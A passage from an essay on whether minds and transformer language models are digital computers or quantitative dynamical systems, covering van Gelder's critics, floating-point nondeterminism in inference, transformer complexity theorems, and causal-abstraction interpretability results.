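Van Gelder's definition of "dynamical" doesn't require continuity, as the one-unit network showed, but several commentators thought he had equated the word with "continuous". Beer, for example, offered cellular automata as a counterexample. These are grids of cells in which each cell has one of a few states and updates it according to its neighbours' states.

Discreteness is not enough to make something a digital computer. A die thrown once a minute has six separate values, and the throws come in a discrete order, but no algorithm determines the next value from the present one. A cellular automaton does follow an algorithm, but it meets van Gelder's last condition only if its patterns correspond systematically to some subject matter.

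In his commentary, the philosopher Chris Eliasmith argued that van Gelder's stress on continuity was misplaced. He cited an estimate that a single nerve impulse carries about three bits of information, enough to distinguish only eight values, and concluded that a discrete description captures what the brain does. But eight possible arrival times are still ordered from early to late. If a cell responds more strongly the earlier the impulse arrives, the distances between those times affect what happens next. Limited precision therefore makes the scale coarser, but it does not make the values unrelated symbols.

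### Are quantities reliable enough?

Frank van der Velde and Marc de Kamps accepted that minds are dynamical systems but denied that they are quantitative ones, because physical quantities are too unreliable to think with. Their example was a device by Jordan Pollack that recognises strings consisting of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, such as *aaabbb*. An algorithm for this task needs a memory that can grow. Pollack's device uses a single number, which starts at 1, halves with each *a* and doubles with each *b*. If it ends at 1, the numbers of *a*s and *b*s match. (A separate check has to make sure that no *a* comes after a *b*.)

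In principle this works for strings of any length. But suppose the device can hold a value only to within 0.001. After ten *a*s the number should be about 0.00098, so the error can be as large as the number itself. The ten doublings that follow increase that error to about 1. Van der Velde and de Kamps quoted Alan Turing's remark that if there were infinitely many states of mind, some would be "arbitrarily close" and people would confuse them.

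Van Gelder answered that reliability depends on the task and the machine, and that people are unreliable too. He cited Jeffrey Elman's claim that neural networks trained on language make errors similar to human ones. Most readers lose track of a sentence such as "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died", in which they have to match three nouns with three verbs.

The objection works against storing unlimited memory in a single quantity, but not against every quantitative system. The finger model needs the relative phase only to within a few degrees, and its attractors shrink small errors, whereas Pollack's doubling enlarges them. Van der Velde and de Kamps themselves proposed building discrete states out of attractors, which still uses distances, though at a lower level.

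### Was the governor a bad example?

The year before the commentaries appeared, Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, had attacked the starting point of van Gelder's argument, the suggestion that minds might be more like Watt's governor than like a Turing machine. Eliasmith replied that the two can't play the same role in a theory. A Turing machine is a mathematical object, and mathematicians have proved that the members of its class are equivalent. The governor is one physical device, so it doesn't determine which other systems belong in its class. It also couldn't serve as a building block for models of the mind, as artificial neurons do for other models, and van Gelder himself rejected that idea. It could therefore serve only as an analogy.

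This is correct, but it matters less after 1998, because anyone can now check a system against the definition of a quantitative system instead of judging how similar it is to the governor.

Eliasmith's criticism about representation is harder to answer. In 1995 van Gelder said that representation, computation, step-by-step operation and division into subtasks normally occur together in a device, and that the governor has none of them. But he also said that dynamical models of the mind could contain representations, in the form of attractors or trajectories. Eliasmith asked why, if representations can take so many forms, the angle of the governor's arms isn't one. He also noted that the psychologists behind van Gelder's main example, a model of how motivation leads to action, called their own model computational. If it contains representations and computes, while changing continuously according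 to differential equations, then it has two of the four properties without operating step by step.

Van Gelder's 1998 article drops most of this, since it opposes only *digital* computation and allows dynamical systems to have representations. Representation therefore can't mark the boundary between the two kinds of system.

### Computation without an algorithm

Gerard O'Brien, in *Digital computers versus dynamical systems* (1998), argued that van Gelder had run two questions together. One is whether a system computes, which for O'Brien means that it processes representations. The other is whether its mechanism is digital. The answers can combine in four ways:

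| | Digital mechanism | Non-digital mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| With representations | a symbol-processing program | a neural-network model of the brain |
| Without representations | Rodney Brooks's robots, as the commentator Ronald Chrisley described them | Watt's governor, as van Gelder described it |

Van Gelder objected that his distinction cuts across these two questions rather than confusing them. He is strictly right, but his names for the two sides make the questions easy to confuse. He uses "computational hypothesis" for the top left-hand box alone, which suggests that nothing in the right-hand column computes.

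Analog computers matter to the distinction because they are both computers and quantitative systems. Beer complained that van Gelder's definitions didn't mention them. An electronic analog computer can use one voltage for the angle of the governor's arms and another for their velocity, with circuits that make the voltages change as the governor's equation requires. Engineers read answers off the voltages, which represent the angle and velocity, but no algorithm moves the machine from one digital state to the next.

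Two commentators, Eric Dietrich and Arthur Markman, argued that thinking requires discrete packets of information because it involves comparison, and any comparison needs them. They drew this lesson from genetics, where biologists had found that inherited traits depend on separate genes rather than blending. Van Gelder's counterexample was a pair of scales, which compares two weights without first converting either into symbols. This refutes the claim about all comparisons, but some kinds of thinking may still need discrete packets.

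A present-day defender of computation could go further and argue that computational theories are already quantitative. There is a good deal of truth in this. In her commentary, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell included neural networks and Bayesian belief networks, which store degrees of belief as probabilities, in her list of computational theories of the mind. In a belief network, raising the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.4 has a different effect from raising it to 0.9, so the distance between values affects what happens next. Robert French and Elizabeth Thomas suggested replacing "dynamical" with "connectionist" (based on neural networks) throughout van Gelder's article, and said the result could have appeared around 1990.

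Van Gelder could reply that the finger model isn't a neural network, and that some people who build neural networks ignore how their states change over time. Even so, if "computation" includes analog machines and probabilistic inference, then "computational or dynamical?" is a bad question. But calling a device a computer in such a wide sense doesn't settle whether it works by following an algorithm, which we would still want to know. For example, Eliasmith quotes a definition by Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, on which a computer is a physical device whose states interact causally and so produce new states. Watt's governor and a door hinge both easily meet that definition.

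### Three proposals for redrawing the map

Michael Wheeler preferred to call any *state-determined* system dynamical, meaning any system whose current state fixes a unique future. Digital computers would then be one kind of dynamical system and quantitative systems another. A particular system could be more or less quantitative, and Wheeler expected the best explanations of playing football to be more quantitative than those of mental arithmetic. Van Gelder pointed out that many dynamical models, including the decision model mentioned earlier, involve chance, so their current state doesn't fix a unique future. Wheeler could easily repair this by letting the state fix the *probabilities* of what comes next. His proposal would still keep van Gelder's contrast between symbols and quantities, but it would apply the contrast within dynamical systems and usefully treat it as a matter of degree.

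William Bechtel thought the missing option was *mechanistic* explanation, in which scientists take a system apart, find out what each part does, and show how the parts together produce the behaviour of the whole. Van Gelder had said that the variables of a higher-level system are "somehow constructed" out of those of a lower-level one, and Bechtel thought that studying mechanisms could show how. For instance, a pathway in the brain might perform a mental function, while each neuron in it sends impulses and the mitochondria in each neuron supply the energy. He saw mechanists and dynamicists as allies, because researchers can learn from the parts which variables to put in the equations. Van Gelder agreed that this could be useful, but he was asking a different question, since we can take both governors apart and only one of them contains something that follows an algorithm.

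Mitchell's own objection was that van Gelder had made people choose between theories of change and theories of structure. She compared this with a dispute in evolutionary biology. Natural selection explains how organisms change, but some biologists complained that it didn't explain which bodily structures were possible, and she thought biology needed both kinds of theory. Dynamical models of the mind have a similar gap. The decision model describes how preferences rise and fall, but it doesn't explain how anything in the brain comes to be a preference or a state of attention. Theories of structure, in turn, describe concepts and beliefs without explaining how they could arise or change.

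The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related point by comparing a trained acrobat with a drunk who lurches down the road bumping into things. Both are dynamical systems. To explain why one does well, we have to bring in information about the world and say when each gets it right. Van Gelder protested that he had never rejected representations, and his 1998 article supports this. But Mitchell and Dennett were right that equations of motion alone don't specify what a state is about. This is a reason to use both kinds of description, though the two remain different.

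### The distinction that remains

Beer concluded that no fact settles whether a mind is a digital computer or a dynamical system, and that the question is which description explains more. This goes too far, since the rule that a given set of variables follows is a matter of fact. But choosing different variables can reverse the answer, and three of the commentaries contain good examples.

Mulhauser imagined a computer that shows balls bouncing across its screen. The lowest level, the physics of its circuits, is quantitative. The next level, a program that copies digital values to the display, is algorithmic. But the best way to predict where a ball will go next is probably to use equations for elastic collisions, which are quantitative again. The levels can therefore alternate between quantitative and algorithmic, whereas in van Gelder's tax example they went from voltages to digits and stopped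 there.

Van Gelder would probably have resisted calling the top level a dynamical system. He said that when a computer calculates the path of a falling stone, nothing in it accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, so the computer only produces a *description* of the fall. This is a good reply when there is a stone outside the computer to compare, but it is less convincing when we want to understand the numbers inside the computer.

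The right description can depend on how much of the behaviour it has to cover. David Noelle gave the example of people who learn to sort objects from an explicit rule and a set of examples. An experiment had found that they sometimes break the rule because a new object looks like an earlier example from the wrong category. An algorithm may be the best description if we consider only how people follow simple instructions over periods of one to ten seconds. Once we include the mistakes, the description also has to account for similarity, which is a kind of distance.

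Alan Bundy described how a neural network that stores logical statements may retrieve an object nobody stored, with the properties most common among the stored objects. He called this a leak, because the lower level shows through the symbolic one. The algorithmic description is accurate for some retrievals and wrong for others, and only the lower-level quantities explain which.

The distinction therefore survives as one between two kinds of rule, once somebody has chosen the variables and specified the range of behaviour. An algorithmic description suits a system if the most compact accurate rule we can find depends only on which value each variable has, so that we could rename the values throughout and lose nothing. A dynamical description suits it if that rule depends on how far apart the values are, by a measure we can specify without first knowing how the system behaves.

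## Is a transformer a digital computer, a quantitative system, or both?

The answer depends on which variables we use to describe the transformer. Three obvious sets are the bits in the chip's memory, the activations those bits encode, and the tokens that go in and come out.

### From bits to activations

The bits on the chip easily meet van Gelder's four conditions for a digital computer. Each memory cell reliably holds a 0 or a 1, the chip passes through its states in a definite order, a program determines each change, and the states can be systematically interpreted as numbers in matrix arithmetic. But we can learn little about a model's behaviour from this interpretation. Two models of the same design run the same program, but because their weights differ, one may write secure code while the other inserts security holes.

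Distances between bit patterns don't help either, because they don't match distances between the numbers. Many language models run in *BF16*, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the power of two and seven for the digits after the leading 1. The largest BF16 number below 1 is about 0.996, and its pattern differs from that of 1 in eight of the sixteen bits. But flipping a single bit in the pattern for 1 can turn it into the pattern for infinity.

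Each activation is made of sixteen such bits, so in van Gelder's terms the system of bits implements a system of activations. The rule for activations consists mostly of weighted sums, which depend on how large the values are. If we gave the 65,536 possible BF16 patterns arbitrary names, we would need a table of more than four billion entries to multiply two of them, and the table would not show that neighbouring values have nearly the same effect. By the criterion of the most compact accurate rule, the activations are therefore quantitative in state, and rounding only makes their scale coarser.

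The activations themselves determine the next token, and there is no second network outside the chip for them to describe. Van Gelder's reply about the falling stone therefore doesn't apply here.

He might still reasonably have doubted that the rule is compact, since a large model has billions of weights, but a lookup table would be far larger. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a table of its full-length inputs would need about $10^{4800}$ rows. A short algorithm may well exist for some part of what a model does, but researchers have to find and test it case by case.

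### Which distance between activations?

Van Gelder's amended definition requires an independent metric, and Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, is one. But the same network can be written down in many ways, and the distances can differ between them.

Rescaling a network's units can change which inputs have the closest activations without changing the network's outputs. For example, suppose two units replace negative sums with zero, and inputs A, B and C give them activations of (3, 1), (3, 2) and (5, 1). A is then at a distance of 1 from B and 2 from C. If we multiply the second unit's incoming weights and bias by 8 and divide its outgoing weights by 8, the next layer receives exactly what it received before. (Since 8 is a power of two, there is normally not even a rounding difference.) But the activations are now (3, 8), (3, 16) and (5, 8), so A is at a distance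 of 8 from B and still 2 from C, and its nearest neighbour has changed from B to C.

This trick works less well on the residual stream. Many transformers rescale a token's vector to a standard length before each layer processes it, so stretching one coordinate would change the result. We can still rotate all the vectors and adjust the weights to match, but a rotation preserves Euclidean distances. Even then, two differences of the same size can affect the output differently, because later layers may use one direction and not another.

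We could instead define the distance between two states as the difference between the next-token probabilities they lead to. Rewriting the network can't change this distance. But we have to run the rest of the network to measure it, so it depends on behaviour, as does Chater and Hahn's count of steps between the states of a Turing machine. The distance is also zero between two contexts that give the same next-token probabilities, even if they give different probabilities for the token after that.

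The model still counts as quantitative, because van Gelder required only that a suitable metric exist, and Euclidean distance is suitable for any one version of the network. However, a statement such as "this state is closer to the harmful region than that one" could be true of one version and false of another with identical outputs. Facts about fixed points and basins depend less on the version. If we measure the state of the one-unit network in tenths, its attractor moves from 0.96 to 9.6, but it is still an attractor.

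The scores from which the model computes its probabilities don't have this problem. For tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = \frac{z_a - z_b}{T}$$

so at a given temperature the probabilities fix the gap between the scores, and no rewrite that preserves the probabilities can change it. The gap is also a distance that we can specify in advance. The last step of the network is therefore quantitative on any reading of the definition.

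### Tokens as symbols

The number that the program assigns to each token, by contrast, is only a name. If we swapped the numbers assigned to "cat" and "seven" throughout, along with their vectors and scores, nothing else would change.

Tokens are therefore digital variables, and they come in a discrete order with an obvious interpretation as text. Van Gelder's remaining condition is an algorithm. At a temperature above zero, the program draws the next token at random, with probabilities that depend on the context. If the random numbers come from a program with a known starting value, we can include that value in the state, and the draw is no longer random. At temperature zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score, so the context should determine the next token. But apart from the impossibly long table of contexts and next tokens, nobody knows how to state this rule in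 terms of tokens alone. To apply it, we have to compute the activations.

The levels in a language model therefore alternate between quantities and symbols, as they did in Mulhauser's example of balls bouncing on a screen. The voltages are quantities, the bits are symbols, the activations are quantities, and the tokens are symbols. A transformer is both a digital computer and a quantitative system, at different levels. Every token the model produces depends on all four levels, so the overlap is neither coincidental nor contrived, although van Gelder expected such cases to be one or the other.

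### Does time have an amount?

Van Gelder's next grade of quantitativeness requires elapsed time to matter as well as state. A language model has several candidates for "time", and Farid separates three iterations, which he calls clocks. The forward pass goes through the layers $\ell$, by the rule given earlier:

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}_{\theta}(x^{\ell})$$

Training goes through steps $t$:

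$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t;\mathcal{B}_t)$$

And generation goes through tokens $n$:

$$y_{n+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big(z(s_n;\theta)/T\big), \qquad s_{n+1} = (s_n,\, y_{n+1})$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on a batch of examples $\mathcal{B}_t$, and $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest. Each step moves the weights in the opposite direction, and the *learning rate* $\eta$ sets how far. Most training programs also rescale the step separately for each weight. In the last line, $s_n$ is the context, and softmax is the formula given earlier that turns scores into probabilities.

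**Layers.** The first equation has the same form as *Euler's method*, a standard way of approximating continuous change. If a quantity $x$ changes at the rate $f(x)$, the method estimates its value a short time $h$ later by adding $h\,f(x)$ to $x$. A residual layer looks like a step with $h = 1$. On this reading, the tokens are particles moving through space, and attention is the force between them.

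We can test this reading by replacing one full step with two half steps. If layer time is a quantity, the result should barely change. Suppose a layer's update is $-0.1x$. Starting from 1, a full step gives 0.9, two half steps give 0.9025, and continuous change gives about 0.905. But if the update is $-1.5x$, a full step gives −0.5, two half steps give about 0.06, and continuous change gives about 0.22. The full step has the wrong sign, so in this case the layer is not approximating any underlying smooth motion.

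Whether a trained network passes such a test is an empirical question. Farid reports that whether a network converges to a continuous process as depth grows depends on how developers initialise it and scale each layer's update. Each layer also has its own weights, and the model doesn't define any layer between the seventh and the eighth. Without evidence that a particular model passes, we should treat its layers as ordered steps that act on quantities.

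The case for quantitative time is stronger for training, because the learning rate $\eta$ acts as the length of a step. Take a single weight whose error is $5\theta^2$, so that each step multiplies it by $1 - 10\eta$. Two steps at $\eta = 0.01$ leave 81% of the weight, and one step at $\eta = 0.02$ leaves 80%, so the number of steps times the learning rate measures something like elapsed time. But at $\eta = 0.21$ each step multiplies the weight by −1.1, and it swings back and forth more and more widely, which would never happen if it moved downhill continuously. Farid notes that training sits at the edge of this kind of instability at the step sizes people use in practice, which makes elapsed time a rough guide at best.

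Half a token means nothing, so generation has no rate of change. But in many current models, the distance between tokens matters as well as their order, because the attention weight between two tokens depends on how many positions apart they are. We therefore could not replace the positions with names from the New York City telephone directory, as van Gelder suggested for the steps of a Turing machine. Farid also describes a variant in which the program feeds back an average of the possible next tokens' vectors instead of one drawn token. That makes generation a continuous map, which is easier to analyse, but people do not run language models this way.

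### One prompt, eighty answers

At temperature zero, the same model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

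The problem comes from rounding. On a computer, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to such a large number, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. The order of additions can therefore change the result of a weighted sum, which in a large model has thousands of terms.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, suggest that the order of additions varies with the timing of parallel operations on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, and its evidence is convincing. When its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical to the bit. They trace the variation to the server, which processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it determines how the chip splits up its sums. After the researchers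 rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order, a model gave 1,000 identical answers to the same prompt. The rewritten operations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect test results. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on five benchmarks, always choosing the highest-scoring token. For each they tried twelve set-ups, combining two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. They also compared three number formats, BF16, FP16 and FP32, which keep 7, 10 and 23 binary digits after the leading 1, respectively. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

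| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The DeepSeek models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, varied most. The test has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems, a smaller effect than it may seem. But the text of the answers changed a great deal. In BF16, the length of the DeepSeek models' answers on this test had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens. On another mathematics benchmark, over 90% of the first model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32. The study didn't include models above 70 billion weights.

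The quantitative description explains where the texts part. If rounding moves no score by more than $\varepsilon$, the highest-scoring token can change only when its lead is at most $2\varepsilon$. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The first pair corresponds to a gap of about 0.125 between the scores, and the second to practically none. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 happen to be exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one score could account for the switch. After the switch the contexts contain different tokens, and later differences no longer depend on rounding alone. (Whether nearby states inside a model also drift apart chaotically is a separate experimental question.)

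These results are consistent with the hardware being digital, since the program produces bit-for-bit identical results when it runs exactly the same batch on the same chip. But this exact rule applies to the whole batch, including other people's requests, so no exact rule connects a single user's prompt to its answer. Rewriting the operations restores an exact rule for individual prompts, but only for one type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes making results identical across chip types by restricting which arithmetic operations the chips may use.

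The weights and the prompt may therefore not be enough to specify the system that a safety claim is about. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one test at temperature zero may comply on a busier server if the top two tokens had nearly equal scores at some point. A tester who records the gap between the top two scores at each token has better evidence than one who records only the text.

### What can one forward pass compute?

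Computer scientists have also proved results about which problems transformers can solve. This question is trivial for a model with a limited context and a fixed number of bits, because a finite table could list every possible input with its output. The theorems therefore assume that the input can be arbitrarily long while the number of layers stays fixed. Under these assumptions, the problems a transformer can solve depend on how precise its numbers are and whether it is allowed to write intermediate steps before it answers.

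*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma, 2024) proves that a transformer that must answer after a single forward pass can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, assuming that each number has a constant number of bits and the machine rounds after every addition. AC⁰ consists of the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

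Earlier work had shown that AC⁰ excludes *parity*, the problem of telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. So a fixed-precision transformer, however large its weights, is weaker on this task than the two-state machine described earlier. The transformer has to combine all the symbols in a fixed number of layers, while the machine takes one step per symbol.

Rounding helps explain why parity is hard for a transformer. Changing one symbol always reverses the parity, but if attention averages 1,000 symbols equally, that change moves the average by only 0.001. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so the change may be lost when the average is rounded.

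More precision helps up to a point. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, analyzes transformers whose precision in bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to count the symbols. These transformers can solve only problems in a larger class, TC⁰, whose circuits may also contain gates that check whether at least a given number of inputs are 1. TC⁰ includes parity, but if it is smaller than the next standard class, as most theorists believe, it excludes tracking five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps. A finite-state machine can do this with only 120 states, one for each arrangement of the cups.

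Intermediate steps can extend what a transformer can compute, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. To track whether the number of 1s in the string 1011 is odd or even, a transformer can write "odd, odd, even, odd", where each word depends only on the previous word and the next symbol. Li and colleagues prove that with $T$ such steps, a transformer with constant precision can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve. Their proof lets the vectors grow slowly with the length of the input and allows different weights for each length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of weights for all lengths, with logarithmic precision, idealised attention and slightly modified normalisation. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input length, their transformers solve exactly the problems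 that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, they can imitate any Turing machine, so some questions about their behaviour are undecidable.

When a transformer writes out its steps, the text serves as the Turing machine's tape. Tokens are discrete and don't change once written, so errors in the activations build up from one step to the next only if they are large enough to change a token. Storing results as symbols lets the transformer avoid the unreliability that van der Velde and de Kamps found in Pollack's device.

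All these theorems concern what a transformer could do with suitable weights. They don't show that training finds those weights, or that a model that writes "odd, odd, even, odd" uses those words to reach its answer.

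## When is it true that a network follows an algorithm?

To claim that a network follows an algorithm, a researcher has to match the network's activations with the algorithm's states. A programmer decides this matching when writing an ordinary program, but for a trained network the researcher has to choose it after training. If there are too few restrictions on that choice, the claim becomes true of almost any system.

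### A rock that runs every program

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state machine. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument before replying to it. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B, and we want to show that a rock implements it between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly. We can call its states during the first minute $s_1$, those during the second minute $s_2$, and so on up to $s_7$, then define A as "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B as "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$". Under these definitions the rock goes through ABABABA, and the same method works for any other sequence. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the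 word processor WordStar (cited by the philosopher Oron Shagrir).

Chalmers replies that the rock must follow the machine's table in circumstances that didn't arise as well as in those that did. If the table has A leading to B, the rock must go from A to B however it got into A, even if a cloud passes over at 12:03. The table may also contain transitions that never occurred, such as C to D, and Putnam's recipe gives no reason to think the rock would make them.

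Chalmers goes on to show that these requirements are easy to meet. A clock that reliably runs through its states, together with a dial that stays wherever it is set, meets them for any machine that takes no input. Machines with inputs are harder to imitate, because the next state has to be right for every possible input, but a device that keeps a complete record of its inputs can do it. The record determines which state the machine would be in, so we can define each machine state as the set of all records that lead to it. Chalmers compares a program that always outputs zero with one that tests whether its input is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we add a dial and an input record to the first program, it counts as running the second, although nothing in it tests for primes.

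His solution is to require the states to have parts. Each variable of the program must have its own region of the physical system, and each region must change in response to the others as the program specifies. To implement a Turing machine with a thousand squares of tape, a system needs a thousand regions that interact in the right way, and a rock is very unlikely to have them.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of a program, meaning the states the program passes through on one run. Even if this is true, a trace can't support a safety claim, which has to cover untested inputs. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, argues that the flaw is in how Putnam matches a system's states to a program's. By his logic, a list of whole numbers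 could run any Turing machine, with the number N standing for step N. But such a matching only lists the steps of the computation, so somebody has to run the program first to write it down. Chater and Hahn's distance between machine states has the same fault.

### Swapping activations between two runs

*Causal abstraction* makes Chalmers's requirement testable by experiment. Under this definition, a network implements an algorithm if intervening on matched parts of the two changes their outputs in the same way.

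*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that illustrates this. The network receives two pairs of items. It should answer "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. One algorithm for this has two intermediate variables, $L$ and $R$, which record whether the first and second pairs match, respectively. The answer is "yes" when $L = R$. The paper's items are short lists of numbers, but the examples here use fruit.

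1. Run the network on a base input, such as apple, apple, pear, plum. $L$ is true and $R$ is false, so the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a second input, such as fig, lime, kiwi, kiwi. Here $L$ is false and $R$ is true, and the answer is again "no". Save the activations that supposedly hold $L$.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite those activations with the saved ones.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. $L$ and $R$ are now both false, so the algorithm's answer is "yes".

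If the network's answer also changes to "yes", it passes this trial. It can't pass by copying the answer from either earlier run, since both were "no". Researchers repeat this procedure, called an *interchange intervention*, on many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm agree.

They also have to find the activations that hold $L$. Single neurons tend to be a poor choice of variables, so a method called *distributed alignment search* first applies a reversible function, the *alignment map*, to a whole layer. Researchers swap some of the transformed values and then undo the transformation. They train the map by gradient descent until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. If the map can only rotate the activations, the search assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, which is that the network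 stores each variable along certain directions in activation space.

### When the mapping does the work

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits the alignment map to rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible function will do, every algorithm that solves a task is a perfect match for every network that solves it. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
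- Any two different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

A layer that loses no information about its input is, in effect, Chalmers's complete record, so the map can compute from it what $L$ should be. The map can also send each swapped state to whatever activations make the network give the required answer. Chalmers ruled out this kind of construction by requiring a separate physical region for each variable, but an alignment map lets the researcher redefine the regions.

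The experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the matching task until it was over 99% accurate. When the maps were rotations, interchange accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, which a researcher might take as evidence about where the network holds $L$ and $R$. With a more powerful, non-linear map, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex map still scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

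They also tested language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences in which two people find a mango and one of them gives it to the other. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned to name the right person. Yet non-linear maps aligned an algorithm for this task with models of all sizes, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights. A successful interchange test with a powerful map is therefore no evidence that the model can do the task.

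One remedy is to restrict the maps to rotations. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly with the model's performance, while the most powerful map was nearly perfect throughout. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring rotations, which sometimes scored higher than the model itself. The restriction could also hide real mechanisms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, although it reports no known case in a pretrained language model.

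Another remedy is to test the map on new material. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in its training data. An advantage of this test is that it requires no assumptions about how networks store information. It isn't sufficient, though, because the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names. A sensible further check is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If that map does equally well, the original map's success isn't evidence of what the network has learned.

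### One network, thousands of explanations

Even if a researcher uses no powerful map and considers only individual neurons, several algorithms may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such algorithms in networks small enough to search almost completely.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These two use different intermediate variables, so they are different claims about what happens inside the network.

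The researchers used both usual strategies. In one, they began with *circuits*, parts of the network that compute the output correctly on their own, and then looked for logical operations that fitted each unit in the circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits, averaging about 536 interpretations each. In the other, they began with two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms passed, with 159 placements in total.

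As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond about four operations didn't reduce it further.

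XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They could not search the rest of the network, so the total is unknown, but the result suggests that the problem isn't limited to tasks as small as XOR.

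Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If all the candidates give the same answer on every possible input, someone who only wants to predict the output can use any of them. But an auditor who wants to remove a harmful mechanism has to know where it is, and explanations that place the same algorithm in different parts of the network would lead the auditor to cut different neurons. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, since one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject an otherwise good candidate. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and about combining several kinds of evidence.

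### Adding on a circle

The most thoroughly studied algorithm in a trained network is one for *modular addition*, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2.

For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers as training data. The main network, which had a single layer, soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement *grokking*.

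The researchers found that the network adds numbers by turning them into angles:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number $a$ goes to the angle $2\pi k a/113$, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of their sum, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.
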